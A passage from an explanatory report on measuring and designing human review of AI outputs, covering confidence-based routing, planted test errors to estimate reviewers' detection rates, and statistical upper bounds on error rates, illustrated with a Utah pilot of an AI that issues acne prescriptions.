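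The review formula shows why this could work. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and the 200 cases it is least sure of contain 30 of them. The reviewer from the first table, who corrects 60% of errors and spoils 3% of correct outputs, checks only these 200. The reviewer corrects 18 errors and adds about 5, leaving about 37. Checking all 1,000 cases would leave about 49, because in the other 800 cases the reviewer would correct 12 errors but add about 23.

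The benefit depends entirely on how well the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy. In this example, nobody sees the 20 errors that the AI was confident about, which could include the most harmful ones. The organisation should therefore also check a random sample of confident cases. Routing would also break rules that require a person to make every final decision, such as Canada's rules for high-impact systems.

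### Planting errors to test reviewers

An organisation can also estimate its reviewers' d and f after launch by mixing known errors and known correct outputs into their normal work. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of d. A reviewer who catches 30 of 50 planted errors has an estimated d of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. The planted errors also need to resemble those the system makes. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a test with only swapped digits would have given a d of 82% and hidden that reviewers missed most errors about the reporting rules.

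Many of the trials above used planted errors to measure reviewers, but none tested whether planting them regularly keeps people alert. It plausibly would, since reviewers who expect to find errors have a reason to keep looking. It might also raise f, if reviewers start seeing errors that are not there. The organisation would need to remove every planted error before any of them affected a real person.

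### What a clean sample can prove

A sample with no errors proves little if it is small, as it was for the scientists who checked a few outputs by eye. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding no errors in n cases therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3/n.

This assumes that the reviewer would have noticed every error. A reviewer who notices only a share d of the errors will see them at a rate of p × d, so the upper bound rises to 3/(n × d).

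These limits matter in a Utah pilot, where an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The table shows what doctors could conclude if they found no errors, using an invented weekly sample of 50.

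| Cases checked | Upper bound if doctors notice every error | Upper bound if they notice 60% |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 3% | 5% |
| First 500 patients | 0.6% | 1% |
| One weekly sample of 50 | 6% | 10% |

After 100 cases with no errors found, when the AI begins to prescribe without prior approval, its error rate could still be as high as 3%, even if the doctors had missed nothing. A single error among the 100 would raise that upper bound to about 4.7%. At a 3% error rate, treating 10,000 patients would produce 300 wrong prescriptions. The restriction to skin treatments probably limits harm more at this point than the evidence from the first 100 patients does.

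Rare errors are even harder to rule out. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one in 1,000 patients, there is a 61% chance that it will make no such mistake in the first 500. The AI can also have a low overall error rate but a high one for a small group. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If 10 of the first 500 patients were pregnant and the AI treated all 10 correctly, its error rate for pregnant patients could be as high as 26%.

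The weekly sample can detect a sudden decline only if it is fairly large. If a fault raised the error rate to 5%, a doctor who noticed 60% of errors would find at least one in a sample of 50 about 78% of the time. At an error rate of 2%, the chance would be 45%. Combining a year of weekly samples would give a much tighter bound, but only if the system and its patients stayed the same all year.

Doctors could make the same number of checks more useful. In the first stage, they could choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's prescription, which would make them less likely to approve its errors out of deference. Later, they could sample more heavily from groups of patients in which a mistake would be dangerous. If the company changes the model, the earlier cases become much weaker evidence about its error rate, and doctors should go back to approving every prescription for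 a while.
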